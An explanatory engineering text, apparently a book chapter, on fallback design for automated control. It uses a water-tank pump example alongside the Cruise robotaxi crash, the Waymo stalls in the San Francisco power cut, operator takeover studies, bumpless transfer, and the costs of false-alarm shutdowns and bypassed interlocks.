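The arrangement in the last row needs only two extra float switches and a relay. The pump fills the tank from 4 to 8 m in 133 seconds, the town draws it down in 200 seconds, and the cycle repeats about 260 times a day. This wears the pump, which runs regardless of the price of electricity, but the town has water even if both the learned tool and the level sensor have failed. The interlock at 9.5 m stays in place in case the upper switch sticks. The arrangement would also need a generator to work in a power cut, so engineers have to list the failures that a fail-operational design is meant to survive.

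### A fallback chosen on the wrong diagnosis

Equipment with several possible fallbacks may choose between them using the same faulty information that caused the trouble. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the next few seconds from investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

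| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The taxi hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | A front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over with her underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect while it is still moving |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest |

The taxi dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph and could have gone on for up to 100 feet. It stopped early because one wheel was slipping against her legs. No part of the software had recognised that a person was trapped, though her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout.

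Pulling over is a sensible response to a side impact, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash. In its recall notice to NHTSA, Cruise stated that the software had wrongly classed the collision as a side impact and therefore ordered the car to pull over. Cruise used machine learning to predict where pedestrians would go, but neither Koopman nor the recall notice describes the collision detector as learned.

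The industry calls the state the taxi was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash and does not guarantee the lowest risk. He argues that after a collision a car should not move until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it, and that it should wait briefly for remote staff.

A rough calculation supports him. If p is the probability that someone is trapped, moving is the better choice only when:

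p × harm of moving with someone trapped < (1 − p) × harm of staying in the lane

If dragging a person is 1,000 times as harmful as blocking a lane, p has to be below about 0.1%. Showing that a detector is this reliable would take about 3,000 failure-free tests on realistic collisions. Cruise's software was far less certain than that. The taxi had braked because it treated an unidentified object ahead as a possible pedestrian, but it then pulled over without taking that possibility into account.

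A reading of 0 m for the tank level could mean that the tank is empty or that a cable is loose. Running the pump at full power is right if the tank is empty but floods the site if the cable is loose. A pump flow of 0.2 m³/s is tolerable in both cases because it supplies the town without raising the level. It does not refill an empty tank, and if demand halves, a half-full tank overflows after 500 seconds, but that is enough time to look at the tank before choosing a stronger response.

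### Many units falling back at once

Koopman suspects that Cruise's eagerness to clear the road came partly from earlier criticism of its taxis for blocking traffic. Waymo's cars had the opposite problem on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe. So many cars asked at once that requests piled up, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

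City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it probably counted stoppages as cars, because Waymo's whole Bay Area fleet is just over 800, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed for 40 minutes.

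Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that about 70 remote staff are on duty at any time for its fleet worldwide (CBS News, *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*). With more than 2,500 cars, that is one person for about 36 cars, which may be enough on a normal day. If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 people can answer 140 a minute. At 100 requests a minute, there is almost no wait. At 200 a minute, the backlog grows by 60 every minute, and after ten minutes a new request waits more than four minutes. Each waiting car also holds up others, which may then need help too.

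CBS News gives another cause, which more staff would not have solved: the failure of the mobile network that linked the cars to their staff. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor quoted in the same report, said that the cars could have pulled over without a connection but that regulators had required one. Under either explanation, a fallback meant for single cars depended on something the whole fleet shared.

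A similar failure followed in China on 31 March 2026, when more than 100 driverless taxis run by the internet company Baidu stopped in Wuhan. Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) describes passengers afraid to get out because their taxis had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. Police reported a "system malfunction" and no injuries. According to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary published 100 days later, the taxis stopped where they were because they had lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, and several cars ran into the back of them. That explanation is plausible, but the police statement does not confirm it.

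If 100 taxis each stopped for ten minutes a day at unrelated times, fewer than one would be stopped at any moment on average, and a small recovery crew could cope. A lost connection stops them all in the same minute. A safety case based on one vehicle at a time will not cover this. Bryant Walker Smith, writing about the San Francisco outage for Stanford CIS, Stanford's centre for internet law, observed that stopped vehicles can also block one another. Crews may therefore have to free them in a particular order.

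The two broad remedies are to add remote-assistance capacity and to make each vehicle less dependent on outside help. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, calls for rules that would ensure backup remote operations in a catastrophic failure. A draft of a compulsory Chinese standard, completed in June 2026, would require automated cars to respond reasonably on their own when communications or remote assistance fail. Waymo has similarly given its cars information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. But the company had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution, so fewer requests also mean fewer human checks.

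Local fallbacks seem the better foundation, since even a large remote staff can't help once the connection is lost. But a car should still wait for a person in some cases. After a collision, moving can kill someone, and remote staff are usually free because few cars crash at the same time. A dark traffic light is different because every car in the district faces the same problem at once.

### Handing the problem to a person

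The simplest fallback, in principle, is to alert an operator. If the alert comes when the tank is half full and the pump is at full power, the operator has 167 seconds before the tank overflows. If the operator takes 30 seconds to reach the screen, 60 to work out that the level sensor has stuck and 20 to choose and send a command, 57 seconds remain. If the alert comes when the water is at 8 m, the tank overflows after 67 seconds, before the operator has finished diagnosing the fault.

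The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the wider problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough, which leaves people with the hardest ones. An operator who takes over in an emergency needs more skill than one who runs the plant every day, but gets less practice. The operator also has to watch a system that rarely fails, and vigilance research suggests that people cannot do this well for more than about half an hour.

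Bainbridge also pointed out that automatic control can hide a fault until it is too large to control. Suppose a leak in the tank grows slowly. A controller with integral action speeds up the pump to match, so the level stays at the setpoint until the leak reaches 0.3 m³/s and the pump is at full power. Then the level starts to fall, and the operator takes over with no spare pumping capacity, having missed hours of warning. Displaying the pump's flow next to the level would have shown the trend.

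Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, measured how long 26 people in a simulator took to resume driving at 70 mph when there was no emergency. The times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. In the slowest case, a real car would have travelled about 800 m. The drivers had no reason to hurry, so the upper figure does not show how slowly they would react to danger. But the average time would be a poor basis for a design, because the system has to work for slow drivers too.

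Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Drivers took over faster in more urgent situations and when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower when using a handheld device. Taking hold of the wheel only begins a takeover, because a driver can do that before understanding the traffic.

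Automation may erode people's judgement more than their handling skills. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft handling remained mostly intact, even among those who seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. The tank's operator would likely have similar trouble working out which reading to believe, and practice at turning the pump on and off by hand would not help with that.

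More recent evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced a learned tool for spotting growths in the bowel. When these doctors worked without the tool, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the drop, but its results from 1,443 examinations suggest that skills can fade within months.

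None of these studies took place in a plant's control room, so an owner can't use them to decide how many seconds to allow. They do cast doubt on human supervision as a safeguard when time is short. CISA and its partner agencies advise owners to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop. They also recommend training staff to check a tool's output against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage or what they can see and hear. For the tank, that could mean looking at the water. An operator can be a safeguard with several minutes and a second source of information, but probably not with 57 seconds and only the tool's own display.

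It is therefore better to let automatic equipment stabilise the process and have a person work out what happened. With the two float switches keeping the level between 4 and 8 m, the operator has hours instead of seconds to do this.

### Returning to normal control

A careless return can cause a new disturbance even when the original fault is gone. Suppose a simple controller has been running the pump at 0.24 m³/s with the level at 5.5 m, and the operator switches back to a controller with integral action and a setpoint of 6 m. If that controller's accumulated total is still 0.3 m³/s from before the fault, its first command is:

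0.2 + 0.1 × (6 − 5.5) + 0.3 = 0.55 m³/s

The pump jumps to full power. Engineers avoid this with bumpless transfer, which sets the total so that the new controller's first command equals the present flow:

total = 0.24 − 0.2 − 0.1 × (6 − 5.5) = −0.01 m³/s

A neural network may have no such total to reset. The owner can instead run it in the background and return control to it only after its proposals have stayed within, say, 0.02 m³/s of the active controller's commands for ten minutes. If the network is useful because it behaves differently, the two may never agree that closely. The owner can then hand over control gradually, with the safety filter checking each blended command.

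Staff need to find out why the tool lost control before they let it return, because smooth switching does not show that it is fit to do so. For example, when the float switch on the tank cuts the pump's power, the level begins to fall, the float drops and the pump restarts, possibly under the same faulty command. A latch prevents this by keeping the pump off until someone resets it. But the town then has only 475 seconds of water, counting from a level of 9.5 m, so an unstaffed tank with a latch needs a second way to supply the town.

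Cruise kept its fleet running after the crash, which its chief executive described as an extremely rare event. California suspended its permits 22 days later. NHTSA's *Investigation* (2025) records that Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and said that with its update, the car "would have remained stationary" in the October crash. Replaying one accident is a necessary test, but it does not show how often the new software would remain in a dangerous traffic lane after a minor knock, or misjudge a different collision. Cruise had ceased operations by the time the agency closed the case after the recall, so the update never built up a record on public roads.

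Fleets also have to recover in stages. During the San Francisco outage, Waymo paused its service and had its cars pull over and park, so that it could return them to their depots in waves without adding to the congestion. Pumps have to restart in stages too, because an electric motor connected directly to the mains draws several times its normal current as it starts. If a water company restarted 50 pumps together after a power cut, it could cause another power cut.

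Recovery plans are of little use if nobody has practised them. Cruise had a playbook for responding to crashes, but staff did not follow it because it was "too manually intensive". They first classed the crash as minor, and the company took two hours to treat it as a major incident with an injury. Koopman recommends regular practice and found no mention of it in the investigation reports. In one case, San Francisco's emergency services spent almost an hour trying to reach Waymo. Officials also objected that first responders had to move stalled cars, which they did not consider the city's job. A fallback that relies on another organisation's staff needs that organisation's agreement and a tested phone line.

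The tank's owner could run it on the two float switches for one day a month. If the learned tool saves the same amount every day, this gives up about 3% of the savings. The exercise gives operators practice and lets them find a stuck switch before an emergency. Staff should start with the tank well above 4 m and someone standing by, because an untested fallback can fail during the rehearsal.

### Needless shutdowns and bypassed safeguards

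Stopping the equipment at any sign of trouble can leave the town without water. Suppose the fault detector can cut the pump's power, the tank is half full at each false alarm, and each stop lasts ten minutes while the operator checks. The tank runs dry after 250 seconds, so the town has no water for the remaining 350. At 8.64 false alarms a day, the town would be without water for about 50 minutes daily.

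Whether an automatic stop is worthwhile depends on the share of alarms that are real and on what each kind of mistake costs:

share of real alarms × harm prevented > share of false alarms × cost of a needless stop

If only one alarm in 870 is real, automatic stops are worthwhile only if the harm prevented by a real alarm is at least 869 times the cost of a needless stop. If a needless stop costs $1,000 in complaints and lost service, the detector should cut the power only if a real alarm typically prevents more than $869,000 in damage. Otherwise it should alert the operator and leave automatic stops to the float switch, which rarely trips without cause.

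This calculation leaves out how people react. CISA and its partners list unnecessary downtime among the risks of erroneous alarms, and staff who face it repeatedly have a reason to disable the safeguard. An explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people in 2010. The rig's chief electronics technician told investigators that managers had stopped the general alarm from sounding automatically because they did not want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning.

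Even occasional bypassing can outweigh the quality of the equipment. The tank's interlock fails on one demand in 100. If staff bypass it 5% of the time, or about 18 days a year, its probability of failure on demand becomes:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595

The interlock is now six times as likely to fail, and it no longer reaches the middle of the SIL 1 range. Even a perfect interlock would only reduce the probability of failure to 0.05. The true risk may be higher, because staff are most likely to bypass an interlock during start-ups, repairs and unusual conditions, when the water is also more likely to reach the interlock.

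Staff need bypasses to test and repair equipment, so forbidding them altogether is unrealistic. The owner can require a named person to approve each bypass, have it expire automatically at the end of the shift, and post someone to watch the water while it is active. Removing the reason for bypassing also helps. With three float switches and a rule that two must agree, one stuck float no longer stops the pump. Like any majority vote, this guards only against failures that the switches do not share, and all three still depend on one contactor.
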